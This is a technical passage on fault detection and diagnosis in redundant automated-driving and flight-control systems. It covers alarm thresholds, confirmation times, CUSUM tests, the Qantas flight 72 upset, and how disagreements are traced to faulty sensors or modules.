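The sum runs over adverse events such as a collision or leaving the lane. P is the probability of the event, estimated from quantities such as the time left before a collision, and S is its severity. For a collision with a person or vehicle, S ranges from 1 to 2 depending on the impact speed. The limit for unreasonable risk is 0.25, which the experimenter chose by intuition. The risk from a collision therefore exceeds the limit when its probability is above 25 percent for the least severe impact, or above 12.5 percent for the most severe.

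Both world models contain the crate and both plans avoid it, so all four combinations of plan and world model are safe and the monitor reports no disagreement. The result is different for the tree.

| | In A's world model, tree at 45 m | In B's world model, tree at 46 m |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, stops after 44.4 m | Safe | Safe |
| Plan B, stops after 45.5 m | Collision | Safe |

Each plan is safe in its own channel's world model, so a channel that checked only its own plan would detect no danger. The monitor detects the danger only when it tests plan B in A's world model.

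Three channels need nine such checks, because the monitor tests each of the three plans in each of the three world models. These checks can correct a misleading majority. In an example from Fu and colleagues, one channel plans to stop for a child crossing the street while the other two plan to drive on. A vote based on similarity would favour driving on, but both of those plans hit the child in the first channel's world model. The world models can also include traffic rules, so if one channel plans to stop for a red light and another plans to accelerate, the second plan is risky in the first channel's world model even though nothing is in the way. Fu and colleagues had not yet evaluated these cross-checks when they proposed them.

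The method's weakness is that it inherits the other channel's perception errors. If the tree is really at 46 metres, both plans are safe, but the table is the same, so the method raises a false alarm. A ghost object, which a channel reports although nothing is there, makes every plan through that spot look dangerous. *The Safety Shell* points out that harsh braking for a ghost makes the car less safe as well as interrupting the journey. If both channels miss a pedestrian, every combination looks safe.

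Comparing the world models directly would not remove these errors, and it would add false alarms. Differently built perception systems disagree about many details that do not affect driving, and *The Safety Shell* criticises an earlier design because such disagreements could trigger a switch to its fallback. Testing the plans avoids most of these false alarms but detects real errors later. If a channel misses a car two lanes away, the monitor won't react until a plan brings the vehicle near that car.

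### Consistency over time

A controller can safely pass the crate on either side, but if it changes sides every half second, it may end up driving straight at the crate. Each of its plans still looks safe when the monitor checks it, so the monitor has to compare the controller's current output with its earlier output to detect the problem. Kang and colleagues wrote a simple check of this kind, which flags a vehicle whose bounding box disappears from a video and soon returns. Of the 50 flagged cases they inspected, 48 contained a detection error.

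Planned actions are harder to compare this way, because some controllers choose them partly at random. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied robot controllers that learn from human demonstrations and generate actions by random sampling. If the demonstrators sometimes went left round an obstacle and sometimes right, the controller may do either. Two samples can then differ greatly even if the controller's probabilities of choosing each action have not changed.

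Their monitor, Sentinel, therefore compares probability distributions. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again. If it plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. Sentinel draws a batch of samples from each plan's distribution and estimates the distance between the distributions for this shared period, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence or a similar measure. It then adds up the distances over the whole run:

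η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₘ,

where m is the number of times the controller has replanned. Sentinel raises an alarm when η exceeds a limit based on successful runs. The running total can reveal persistent jitter even if no single change is large.

In a simulation, two robots had to close boxes, some with sizes outside the training data. On those boxes, one version of the consistency check detected 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 7 percent of successful runs. A simpler version, which measured the distance between sampled actions, detected every failure but raised false alarms in 73 percent of successful runs.

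This check needs no second channel, and it can detect a failure that a comparison of identical channels would miss. If two copies of a controller receive the same inputs and use the same random numbers, they switch from left to right together and never disagree, but each copy's η still rises. η also rises when a change of plan is justified, for example when a child runs into the road.

The consistency check is weak against a controller that is consistently wrong, such as one that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it detected only 44 percent of them. A differently built second channel might disagree with such a controller, but Agia and colleagues did not test that. They added a vision-language model, a neural network that can answer questions about images, to judge from video whether the robot was making progress. Together the check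 and the model detected 93 percent of the failures, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The model took 14 seconds on average to respond. That is acceptable for a stalled robot, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 280 metres in that time.

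## Setting the threshold and the confirmation time

Agia and colleagues used successful runs to set the threshold for their running total, so that ordinary variation would rarely exceed it. Any difference threshold has a lower limit because the outputs of healthy controllers also differ, and an upper limit that depends on how large an error the machine can survive and for how long. The threshold needs to lie between these limits, which is not always possible.

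### False alarms and missed detections

Suppose two channels compute the steering order for a car. Each order has a random error that follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The two errors are independent, so the standard deviation of the difference is

σ = √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.707 degrees.

It would be smaller if the channels tended to err in the same direction. Let T be the threshold, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a normal variable lies less than x standard deviations above its average. The chance that two healthy orders differ by more than T is

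P(false alarm) = 2 × [1 − Φ(T/σ)].

The factor of 2 accounts for the fact that either order can be the larger. With a threshold of 3 degrees, the probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one sample in 45,000. A monitor that compares 50 samples a second makes 180,000 comparisons an hour, so it raises about four false alarms an hour.

Now let a fault add a constant f degrees to one order. The difference then varies around f instead of zero, and a single comparison misses the fault with probability

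P(miss) = Φ((T − f)/σ).

| Threshold | False alarms | Chance that one comparison misses a 3° fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 73 an hour | 24% |
| 3° | 4 an hour | 50% |
| 4° | 1 in 360 hours | 92% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more faults go undetected, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both kinds of error, the designer has to make the outputs of healthy controllers agree more closely or use more than one comparison.

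The false-alarm figures also assume that the differences follow a bell curve far into its tail, where real data often depart from it. A harmless timing glitch that produced one large difference in every 10,000 samples would add 18 false alarms an hour at any of these thresholds.

### Waiting for confirmation

The simplest way to use more comparisons is to require several exceedances in a row. If the samples are independent, the chance that three in a row exceed 3 degrees is (2.2 × 10⁻⁵)³, or about 10⁻¹⁴. The false-alarm rate then falls from four an hour to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or one every 500 million hours. Waiting for the third sample adds only 0.04 seconds of delay.

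But successive samples are rarely independent. A gust or a bend in the road lasts much longer than a fiftieth of a second, and so do its effects on the two channels. As an extreme case, suppose each error stays constant for a second at a time. There are then only 3,600 independent differences in an hour. One of them exceeds 3 degrees about every 12.6 hours and stays there for 50 samples, so requiring three exceedances in a row removes none of these false alarms. The false-alarm rate is about 40 million times the rate calculated by assuming independent samples. The confirmation time has to be longer than ordinary disturbances, and a designer can learn how long those last only by measuring them.

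Confirmation also makes real faults harder to detect. A constant fault of 3 degrees exceeds the threshold on half the samples, so any given three samples all exceed it only one time in eight. The table shows how the delay depends on the size of the fault if the samples are independent.

| Constant fault | Chance that three given samples all exceed 3° | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.05% | 45 s |
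| 3° | 12.5% | 0.28 s |
| 4° | 78% | 0.07 s |
| 5° | 99% | 0.06 s |

An intermittent fault can go undetected. If it corrupts two samples, leaves the third normal and then repeats, it never produces three exceedances in a row, however large the errors are. One remedy is a counter that rises by 2 for each exceedance and falls by 1 for each normal sample, with an alarm at 6. Three exceedances in a row still trigger the alarm, and the intermittent fault now triggers it on the fifth sample.

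### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a pattern of intermittent errors got past a time-based filter on an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data units began to send short bursts of wrong values, or spikes, for all its flight parameters. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, by pitching the nose down. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

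The other two units worked correctly throughout, according to an interim ATSB report. The computers compared all three angles. If the values differed significantly, the computers stored the last valid value and used it for 1.2 seconds, according to FlightGlobal. This works for a single short spike, because the bad value is gone by the time the period ends. On flight 72, however, the faulty unit produced spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The first spike started the period, and the computers accepted another as valid when it arrived just after the period expired.

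A very high angle of attack means the wing is about to stall, so the aircraft's stall protection lowered the nose. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, the spikes came from an intermittent problem in the unit's processor, which packaged and labelled data incorrectly. The unit's self-test did not catch them. The magazine says this was the only known case in over 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours in which the filter's limitation led to a pitch-down command. So the filter usually worked, but the designers could hardly have discovered its weakness by waiting for it to appear in service.

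The ATSB records that Airbus then redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one of the three units would not affect it. A longer holding period alone would not have been enough, since spikes at a different interval could have caused the same failure.

### How large an error the machine can survive

The limits so far come from healthy channels, but the machine also sets one. An error δ in the wheel angle gives the car an unwanted sideways acceleration a = v² × δ / L, by the earlier steering formula. If a stays constant, the car drifts sideways by s metres in √(2s/a) seconds.

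Suppose the same car, with axles 2.8 metres apart, has half a metre to spare in its lane. A 3-degree error uses up that half metre in 0.73 seconds at 10 metres per second, and in 0.37 seconds at 20 metres per second. The confirmation time plus the time needed to switch to a fallback must fit within that period.

At 10 metres per second, a 2-degree fault carries the car across the half-metre margin in 0.9 seconds. The three-in-a-row test takes 45 seconds on average to detect the fault, so the car will leave its lane long before the alarm unless position feedback corrects the steering. The 3-degree threshold is therefore too wide for this car, although its false-alarm rate looked excellent.

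Airbus faces the same problem with oscillating control surfaces. A broken part or faulty electrical component can feed a spurious sine wave into the loop that moves an elevator, aileron or rudder. Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret (2016), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System*, explain that which oscillations the monitor must detect depends on the strength of the airframe. Engineers design the structure to withstand a certain range of loads from manoeuvres, gusts and system faults, so the monitor doesn't need to detect oscillations small enough to stay within that range. If larger ones could continue undetected, the engineers would have to strengthen the structure, which adds weight. A more sensitive monitor therefore saves fuel by avoiding that extra weight.

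The requirement takes the form "detect an amplitude of X within Y periods", so the time limit depends on the frequency. With a limit of three periods, the monitor would have three seconds to detect an oscillation of one cycle per second, but only 0.3 seconds at ten cycles per second.

A rule that requires consecutive exceedances works badly for this fault, because an oscillating difference passes through zero twice in every period. With an amplitude of 4 degrees and a frequency of 5 cycles per second, the difference stays beyond a 3-degree threshold for only 0.046 seconds at a time. A monitor that takes 50 samples a second and requires five consecutive exceedances would never raise an alarm.

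The A380's monitor counts differently. It uses a mathematical model of the actuator to calculate where the surface should be, and subtracts this from the measured position. The difference, called the residual, should be zero if nothing is faulty. The monitor splits the residual into frequency bands and counts how often it crosses the threshold in alternate directions. An oscillation adds to the count every half-period, but a steady offset doesn't.

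To tune a newer method of this kind, Goupil and colleagues first set the threshold high enough to keep false alarms acceptably rare, which matters because real oscillatory faults are very rare too. They then measure the smallest oscillation the monitor can detect. If that is larger than the structure allows, they adjust the threshold again.

When no setting meets both requirements, the healthy residual has to shrink. The A380's model keeps quantities such as hydraulic pressure fixed at their most likely values. The A350's model estimates such quantities during flight, so it follows the real actuator more closely and the monitor can detect smaller oscillations sooner. Estimating them in flight makes tuning harder, because the measured position the model uses may contain the fault.

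The newer method uses no actuator model. It measures how well the surface's position follows its command, and declares a fault if the mismatch stays above a fixed or varying threshold for a set time. It has trouble detecting slow oscillations, because the aircraft responds to the moving surface and the control law tries to compensate, which makes the command oscillate at the same frequency as the surface. The two signals then look alike, although one contains a fault. Goupil and colleagues call their first results encouraging, but withhold the actual amplitudes for confidentiality.

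### Adding up small differences

A fault too small to exceed the threshold regularly still shifts the average difference. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects the shift by adding up successive differences. After each sample, the monitor calculates

S = max(0, previous S + d − k),

where d is the latest difference between the two orders and k is a fixed allowance. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. A second sum, which uses −d, covers faults in the other direction.

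Suppose the allowance k is 1 degree and the limit h is 9 degrees. While the channels are healthy, d averages zero, so subtracting the allowance keeps bringing S back to zero. A constant 2-degree fault adds 2 − 1 = 1 degree per sample on average, so S passes the limit after about ten samples, or 0.2 seconds. The three-in-a-row test took 45 seconds to detect the same fault. If the errors are normal and independent, the CUSUM raises fewer than one false alarm in a billion hours.

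The allowance determines which faults the test can detect quickly. A constant fault of half a degree adds less to S than the allowance subtracts, so it would usually go undetected for weeks. A single spike of more than 10 degrees can trigger an alarm, whereas the three-in-a-row test would ignore it. Limiting how much one sample can add to S prevents such alarms.

Persistent errors are a more serious problem. If each error stays constant for a second, as in the earlier case, a difference of 1.2 degrees between healthy channels adds 0.2 degrees to S on each of 50 samples. The total reaches 10 degrees and triggers an alarm. Differences at least that large occur more than 300 times an hour, whereas the three-in-a-row test gave one false alarm every 12.6 hours under the same conditions. The CUSUM is sensitive because it treats each sample as new evidence, but here all 50 samples repeat the same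 error. Designers who want this sensitivity first need to remove lasting differences between healthy channels, for example by giving both channels the same sensor readings.

### Taking the threshold from recorded drives

The calculations above need to know the shape of the error distribution. Conformal calibration avoids this by ranking recorded results. The designer records n drives in which both channels were healthy, and notes the largest difference in each. To keep the chance of a false alarm on a new drive at or below α, the designer sorts these n values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

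(n + 1) × (1 − α),

rounded up, as the threshold.

With 199 recorded drives and a permitted false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the threshold is the value at position 200 × 0.99 = 198 in ascending order, which is the second-largest. When a new healthy drive brings the total to 200, its largest difference is equally likely to have any rank among them, whether or not the differences follow a bell curve. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 199th or 200th, which has a chance of 2 in 200, or 1 percent.

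The argument requires the drives to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them, including the new one, would not change their joint probabilities. The designer uses whole drives because successive samples within a drive are not exchangeable, since each resembles the one before. Exchangeability also fails if the recordings come from summer and the new drive is in winter, or if a software update changes one of the channels.

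The smallest false-alarm rate that n drives can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in ten million one-hour drives takes about ten million recorded hours. The method does not limit the rate of missed detections, because the calibration data contain no faults. If the healthy drives include some large differences, the threshold may end up above the largest difference the car can withstand.

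The guarantee is also an average over all drives, so the rate in some conditions can be much higher. If 5 percent of drives take place in fog, an overall rate of 1 percent could consist of 15 percent in fog and about 0.3 percent in clear weather.

### Different thresholds for different conditions

One answer is to let the threshold change with the conditions. The engineers of the AFTI/F-16 added an allowance for how fast the command was changing. Hyde, Molinari and Thomas (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Computing System with Processing Assurance* (US patent 11,458,997), propose a change in the opposite direction for automated cars. Their monitor scores the agreement between several modules and compares the score with a minimum, called the consistency threshold. The system may make the monitor stricter by raising this minimum in rain or fog, or after it has detected faults. The patent gives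 no test results.

Perception errors are more likely in fog, which is a reasonable argument for a stricter test there, but healthy outputs also spread further apart, which causes more false alarms. In the steering example, suppose fog doubles the standard deviation of each channel's error to 1 degree. Even with independent samples, the three-in-a-row test with its 3-degree threshold then raises about seven false alarms an hour, instead of one in 500 million hours. Lowering the difference threshold to 2 degrees increases the rate to about one every six seconds.

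A related Canadian patent by Hyde, Molinari and Thomas (2024) covers a system that brings the vehicle to a safe stop when agreement falls below the consistency threshold. If fog repeatedly triggers these stops, the car may be in more danger than if it kept moving slowly.

Restoring the clear-weather false-alarm rate would take a threshold of 6 degrees, and a 3-degree fault would then almost never trigger an alarm. Fog raises the lower limit on the threshold but not the upper limit. Driving more slowly raises the upper limit, because sideways acceleration depends on the square of the speed. At half the speed, the car can tolerate four times the steering error for the same length of time. Slowing down in fog therefore allows a wider threshold, and is probably a better first response than requiring closer agreement.

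The argument for a stricter threshold is stronger after an earlier fault, because a fault can become more likely without the healthy outputs spreading any further. If a faulty channel would be wrong by 3 degrees, a single observed difference d multiplies the odds of a fault by e^(6(d − 1.5)) in the clear-weather example. If earlier trouble has already raised those odds a hundredfold, a difference 0.77 degrees smaller gives the same final odds, so the monitor can lower its difference threshold by that amount. But if the earlier "fault" was a false alarm, the stricter threshold produces more false alarms, each of which seems to justify making it stricter still.

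### Testing 24 monitors on a simulated jet

Hübener and colleagues measured both kinds of error in their simulated regional jet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) funded the project, which the Technical University of Berlin carried out with Liebherr-Aerospace, a flight control system manufacturer. The team wrote 24 simple checks and combined them into one monitor, which raised an alarm if any check did.

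*Flight control laws and air data monitors* (Ziehm, 2024), the project's final report, describes a survey of accidents and incidents that found no specific case directly related to an error in developing the control laws. For its tests, the team therefore simulated what such errors might do by injecting 26 failures, in which control surfaces ran away or froze, protections switched on at the wrong time, or the control law used the wrong sign or too high a gain.

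The tests were meant to check whether the monitor reacts before the aircraft is lost. *Test Conditions for Evaluation of FCL-Monitor Effectiveness* (Chernetsov, 2023) lists the conditions that rule out continued safe flight, such as banking beyond 90 degrees or exceeding the maximum dive speed. The simulator could not reproduce flutter or excessive vibration, so the tests left these out. The team assumed that the aircraft could be recovered only if the alarm came at least two seconds before a catastrophic condition.

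Combining the failures with different speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres gave 857 detection tests. The monitor detected 17 of the 26 failures every time. Its lowest detection rate was 37.5 percent, for a failure that wrongly switched on the pitch-angle protection and made the aircraft ignore the pilot's pitch inputs. The aircraft kept flying steadily, so it exceeded no limit. The check that compares elevator commands could have detected this failure with a lower threshold, but that would have caused many more false alarms. Another check required the pilot to move the stick more than halfway, which the simulated pilot did not do. Ziehm expects a real pilot would pull harder when the aircraft did not respond.

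The team considered a detection rate of at least 75 percent acceptable. Three failures had lower rates, one of them 74.5 percent. All three involved a protection that switched on when it should not have.

A further 1,348 tests had no injected failure but included abrupt manoeuvres, turbulence and gusts. Seven of the 24 checks never raised a false alarm. The rudder comparison raised none in normal operation, but did so in 16.9 percent of the tests with the most severe gust, which an aircraft meets about once in 70,000 flight hours. Multiplying the two gives

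0.169 × 1/70,000 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ false alarms per flight hour.

This meets the relaxed limit of 10⁻⁵ that the team accepted for a feasibility study, but it is 24 times the 10⁻⁷ they considered good. Since an alarm from any check counts, the other checks can only add to the total. Raising the thresholds would help but would weaken detection. Hübener and colleagues therefore suggest adding a function that recognises severe gusts, so that the monitor can treat those conditions differently.

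Only one check, which tests whether the nose moves in the direction the pilot asked for, detected the failure with the 37.5 percent result. But it also raised false alarms in 15.5 percent of the tests in normal operation. Ziehm leaves it out of the final list of recommended checks.

Confirmation times caused some of the missed detections. The team had added them to several checks to reduce false alarms. Those checks work only within the normal range of flight conditions, and most failures pushed the aircraft out of that range before the confirmation time passed. The checks then switched off without raising an alarm. Checks on limits such as bank angle kept working but reacted much later than the command comparisons.

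Ziehm concludes that the monitor detects catastrophic failures well enough, but that avoiding false alarms is still difficult and needs further tuning. He warns that both sets of percentages depend heavily on which tests the team chose. Even if the tests were a random sample of flights and a check raised no false alarms in all 1,348, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.2 percent per flight.

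## What a disagreement reveals about the location of the fault

The difference between two outputs is equally large whichever of them is wrong, so finding the faulty part takes information from outside the comparison.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which establishes what is wrong. Identification matters after a drive as well as during it, because designers use fault statistics to decide which component to improve, and regulators may use them to determine who was responsible for an accident.

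### Missed objects and ghosts

When one channel reports a pedestrian and the other does not, a kind of difference that Hyde and colleagues also mention in their patent, either channel may be faulty. The second may have missed a pedestrian, or the first may have reported one who was not there.

The likelier explanation depends on how often pedestrians are there at all. Let each channel miss 2 percent of real pedestrians and report a ghost in 0.1 percent of the frames that show an empty road, and let the channels' errors be independent. On an open road, a pedestrian is present in perhaps 1 frame in 100. Channel A can then be the only one to report a pedestrian in two ways:

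real pedestrian, missed by B: 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0002

empty road, ghost in A: 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.0010

The ghost is five times as likely as the miss, so blaming B would be wrong about five times in six. At a busy crossing, the same channels have the same error rates, but a pedestrian is present in 1 frame in 5. The probability of a miss is then 0.0039 and that of a ghost is 0.0008, which makes the miss about five times as likely.

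If network A detects a pedestrian and network B does not, the car should probably slow down, because hitting a pedestrian is much worse than braking unnecessarily. But the decision to slow down doesn't establish which network was wrong. If the monitor logs every such disagreement as a miss by B, engineers may retrain the wrong network.

Position errors make the count even less reliable. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* points out that a large position error can look like a miss and a ghost at once. If A places a cyclist 20 metres ahead and B places the same cyclist 24 metres ahead, their boxes do not overlap. Each channel then seems to have missed one cyclist and reported another that isn't there, although one channel may be exactly right.

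"Miss" and "ghost" only make sense relative to a reference. *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hu, 2020) calculates rates of missed and false detections by comparing a detector's boxes with reference boxes, which can come from another sensor, another vehicle or known ground truth. The calculation treats the reference as correct, and Hu acknowledges that a wrong reference gives a wrong diagnosis. With only two channels, each is the other's reference, so a disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

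### Faulty inputs and faulty modules

A wrong output can come from the sensor data or from the module that processes the data. The remedy depends on the source, since cleaning a lens does not fix a badly trained network.

When two modules share an input, neither agreement nor disagreement between them rules out a fault in that input. Suppose both use one camera, and mud on the lens hides a cyclist. Both modules report an empty road, so they agree despite the faulty input. Now suppose the lens is clean but low sun washes out the image. Module 1, which was trained on many overexposed images, still detects the cyclist, and module 2 doesn't. Module 2's wrong output makes it look like the faulty part, but it would have been right with a better image.

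When each channel has its own sensor, mud on one lens shows up as a disagreement, but there are also more places the fault could be. If sensor A feeds module 1 and sensor B feeds module 2, any of the four parts could have caused the difference.

Comparing the pipelines' intermediate results helps locate a fault. *Redundancy in Autonomous Vehicles* (Frazzoli, Censi and colleagues, 2021), a patent application by the self-driving company Motional, describes two pipelines that each perceive the surroundings, locate the car, plan a route and compute control signals. If both pipelines produce the same model of the surroundings and the same position but different routes, the difference arose in planning. The design also lets each stage adopt the other pipeline's proposal if that proposal scores better. Both pipelines then work from the same result, so their agreement at later stages is no longer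 evidence that the result is correct.

### Running all four pairings

If both modules can process data from either sensor, the machine can also run the two missing combinations, sensor A with module 2 and sensor B with module 1. The table shows three possible sets of results, using invented distances to a stopped van.

| Pattern | A with 1 | A with 2 | B with 1 | B with 2 | Where the results point |
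|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by sensor | 40 m | 40 m | 31 m | 31 m | One of the inputs |
| Split by module | 40 m | 31 m | 40 m | 31 m | One of the modules |
| One odd pairing | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m | 31 m | Module 2 when it processes B's data |

The original comparison, between A with 1 and B with 2, gives 40 metres against 31 in every row, so it could not have distinguished these cases.

A little algebra shows how far the test can go. Suppose each result is the true distance plus an error from the sensor, s, and an error from the module, m. Then

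(A1 + A2 − B1 − B2) / 2 = s(A) − s(B)

(A1 + B1 − A2 − B2) / 2 = m(1) − m(2).

In the row that splits by sensor, the top line gives 9 metres and the bottom line gives 0, so the difference comes from the inputs. But the true distance has cancelled out, so sensor A's distance may be 9 metres too long, B's may be 9 metres too short, or A's may be 4.5 metres too long and B's 4.5 metres too short. The test therefore identifies the layer that contains the fault, but not which member of that layer is faulty. Any error that both sensors share, or both modules share, also cancels out.

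If sensor A reads 40 metres and sensor B reads 31, a third sensor can help identify the faulty one, provided only one of the three is faulty. A third reading of 40 would suggest that B is at fault, and a reading of 31 would suggest that A is. The sensors can also be checked against a known reference, such as a target at a measured distance in the garage.

The odd pairing calls for another combination,

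A1 − A2 − B1 + B2,

which is zero if the errors simply add up as assumed. In the bottom row of the table it is −9 metres. Module 2 copes with A's data and module 1 copes with B's, so neither sensor B nor module 2 is faulty in general. Something in this particular image, perhaps a reflection, defeats module 2. Even so, three results against one are not proof. In fog, module 2 may be the only one to detect a cyclist, because B's image happens to be slightly clearer and module 1 cannot exploit that.

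The test suits sensors of the same type, because a network trained on camera images can't read lidar data. Two cameras a metre apart may have different views behind a parked van, and the results then differ by sensor even though nothing is broken. A module that carries memory from frame to frame needs a separate copy of that memory for each pairing, or the extra runs will interfere with the normal ones. Running four pairings instead of two doubles the computation, but the machine can avoid most of the extra work by running the additional pairings only after a disagreement, on recorded data.

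### Parity relations and fault signatures

The sums above are useful because the unknown true distance cancels out. Engineers call this kind of equation a parity relation. It combines measurements so that the result, called the residual, should be zero whenever nothing is faulty, whatever the machine is doing. The measurements can be of different kinds, so the third source does not have to be another copy of the same sensor.

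Suppose a car has two gyros that measure how fast it turns. Its speed and steering angle give another estimate of the turn rate, v × δ / L, where L is again the distance between the axles. At 20 metres per second, with the wheels turned by 2 degrees and the axles 2.8 metres apart, this estimate is 14.3 degrees per second. If gyro A reads 14.1 and gyro B reads 17.9, B is probably wrong.

Three residuals compare the three values in pairs. The pattern of residuals that exceed their thresholds is the fault signature.

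| What is wrong | Gyro A against gyro B | Gyro A against steering | Gyro B against steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyro A | Exceeds | Exceeds | Within |
| Gyro B | Exceeds | Within | Exceeds |
| Steering sensor, or the car is skidding | Within | Exceeds | Exceeds |
| Both gyros, by the same amount | Within | Exceeds | Exceeds |

The bottom two rows have the same signature, so no analysis of these three residuals can separate them. The table includes a skid because the steering formula assumes that the tyres grip, so on ice the formula can fail even when every sensor works.

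Thresholds can also alter a signature. The steering estimate is less accurate than a gyro, so comparisons with it need a wider threshold, say 3 degrees per second, against 1 between the gyros. If gyro A is wrong by 2 degrees per second, only the residual between the gyros exceeds its threshold. That pattern matches no row, so the monitor detects the fault but cannot locate it.

Hu uses signatures to distinguish four faults in software that detects objects in camera images. The monitor compares detections with the reference to find images that the network gets wrong although it runs correctly. It identifies missing data by how much the data vary across the image, frozen data by how much they change between frames, and slow processing by timing it.

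A combination of indicators is often more informative than any one of them. If the camera delivers nothing, the image is blank and its variation drops to zero. Consecutive blank frames are identical, so the indicator for frozen data also reacts. A frozen image keeps its normal variation, so checking the variation distinguishes the two faults. A frozen image can also cause missed detections, because the scene has changed since the camera took it. Someone who looked only at the misses would suspect the network, although the fault is in its input data.

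Hu tested the method by injecting these faults. He replaced data with zeros, repeated the previous frame and inserted delays. He also took a network trained on a public image collection and ran it, without retraining, on pictures from a test vehicle. The paper reports that the method detected and separated the faults well. Real faults may be less clear-cut than injected ones. In Hu's own tests, an image partly covered by black patches had more or less variation than normal, depending on the size of the patches, rather than zero variation.

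### Evidence about one channel at a time

A comparison treats both channels alike, so it can't show which one is faulty, but a check on a single channel can. The simplest such check is a self-test, in which a part receives an input with a known correct answer. Frazzoli and colleagues' application includes such a step. When two sensors differ, a diagnostic routine runs on one or both.

Failing a self-test is usually strong evidence that a part is faulty, but passing is weaker evidence that it is healthy. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be faulty, and a self-test finds 80 percent of faults and never fails a healthy part. If A passes and B has no self-test, the odds that the fault is in A rather than B are 0.2 to 1, so there is an 83 percent chance that it is in B. If both have the test and both pass, the odds are even again. On Qantas flight 72, for example, a self-test did not catch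 the fault in an air data unit.

Replaying the recorded input helps separate temporary causes from lasting ones. If the same module gives a different answer the second time, the likely cause was a flipped bit or a timing problem. If it repeats the wrong answer, the cause lies in the program, the trained network, permanently damaged hardware or the recorded data. Running the recording through the same program on another computer then shows whether the hardware was at fault. The replay must start from the module's memory state at the time of the original run and allow for small rounding differences. It cannot rule out a sensor fault, because it feeds the module the same data again.

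Physical limits can show that a channel is faulty without comparing it with another channel. The monitor in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* uses each object's reported speed and direction to predict its next position. It then tests whether the turn rate, the acceleration and the new position are possible. If a car's reported speed jumps by 3 metres per second within a tenth of a second, the implied acceleration is 30 metres per second squared, about three times gravity, so the report must be wrong.

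A reported speed that is always 3 metres per second too high produces no false acceleration. After a tenth of a second, the object is only 0.3 metres from its predicted position, which measurement noise may hide. After half a second, the gap is 1.5 metres. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, who designed this monitor, found in their analysis that longer intervals generally make constant speed errors easier to detect. But if the channel never reports a pedestrian, the monitor has no motion to check. The researchers therefore say that verifying missed objects and ghost objects requires a redundant sensor.

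Past fault rates are another source of evidence. Suppose channel A develops a fault once in 10,000 hours and channel B once in a million. If exactly one of them is faulty, and the monitor detects both kinds of fault equally well, the probability that it is A is

10⁻⁴ / (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶) = 99 percent.

If A then passes the self-test that finds 80 percent of faults, the odds that A is at fault fall from 100:1 to 20:1, which is still a 95 percent probability.

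This result assumes that a fault exists. If the monitor also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, about 91 percent of its alarms are false, 9 percent come from faults in A and 0.1 percent from faults in B. The rates are also based on past faults, so a software update to B could make them obsolete. A system that always shuts down A will be right in 99 faults out of 100, but in the remaining one it will shut down the healthy channel and keep the faulty one.

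### How many faults a system can locate

The gyro table locates one fault but not two. Preparata, Metze and Chien studied the general limit for computers built from many processors that test one another. In their model, a healthy processor reports correctly whether the processor it tests is faulty, while a faulty processor may report anything. An observer who sees all the reports can identify up to t faulty processors with certainty only if there are at least 2t + 1 processors in total, which means three for one fault and five for two.

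Four processors are too few to locate two faults. Suppose P and Q each report that the other is healthy and that R and S are faulty, while R and S each report that the other is healthy and that P and Q are faulty. The reports would be the same whichever pair was faulty. With five processors that all test each other, and at most two of them faulty, at least three are healthy. A faulty processor therefore receives at least three reports that it is faulty, and a healthy one receives at most two.

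Each processor also needs at least t others to test it, however many processors there are. If two processors may be faulty and only P tests Q, a fault in P makes the only report about Q worthless.

For one fault the formula gives three units, so two channels are one too few. This is another form of the symmetry described at the start of this section. The bound is lower than the 3t + 1 processors needed for agreement about a faulty source, because here a reliable observer receives all the reports and the processors do not have to agree among themselves.

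*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), which applies this model to automated driving, identifies the main difficulty as faulty processors whose wrong results are consistent with each other. The bound allows for such results only while no more than t processors are faulty. Beyond t, the observer may identify a healthy processor as faulty, as the majority rule does when two of three processors fail in the same way.

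### Diagnosing a car's perception software

The parts of a perception system do different jobs, so they cannot all test each other. Antonante and colleagues instead list the failures each part can have and draw a diagnostic graph that links every available test to the failures it covers. A test may compare two lists of obstacles or check one output by itself. Together, the test results form a syndrome, which plays the same role as a fault signature.

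One of their examples has a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that merges the two lists of obstacles. One test compares the lidar list with the camera list, and another compares the camera list with the merged list. If both tests fail, the fault could be in the camera detector alone, in any two of the three parts, or in all three. If only one part is faulty, it must be the camera detector, because it is the only part involved in both tests.

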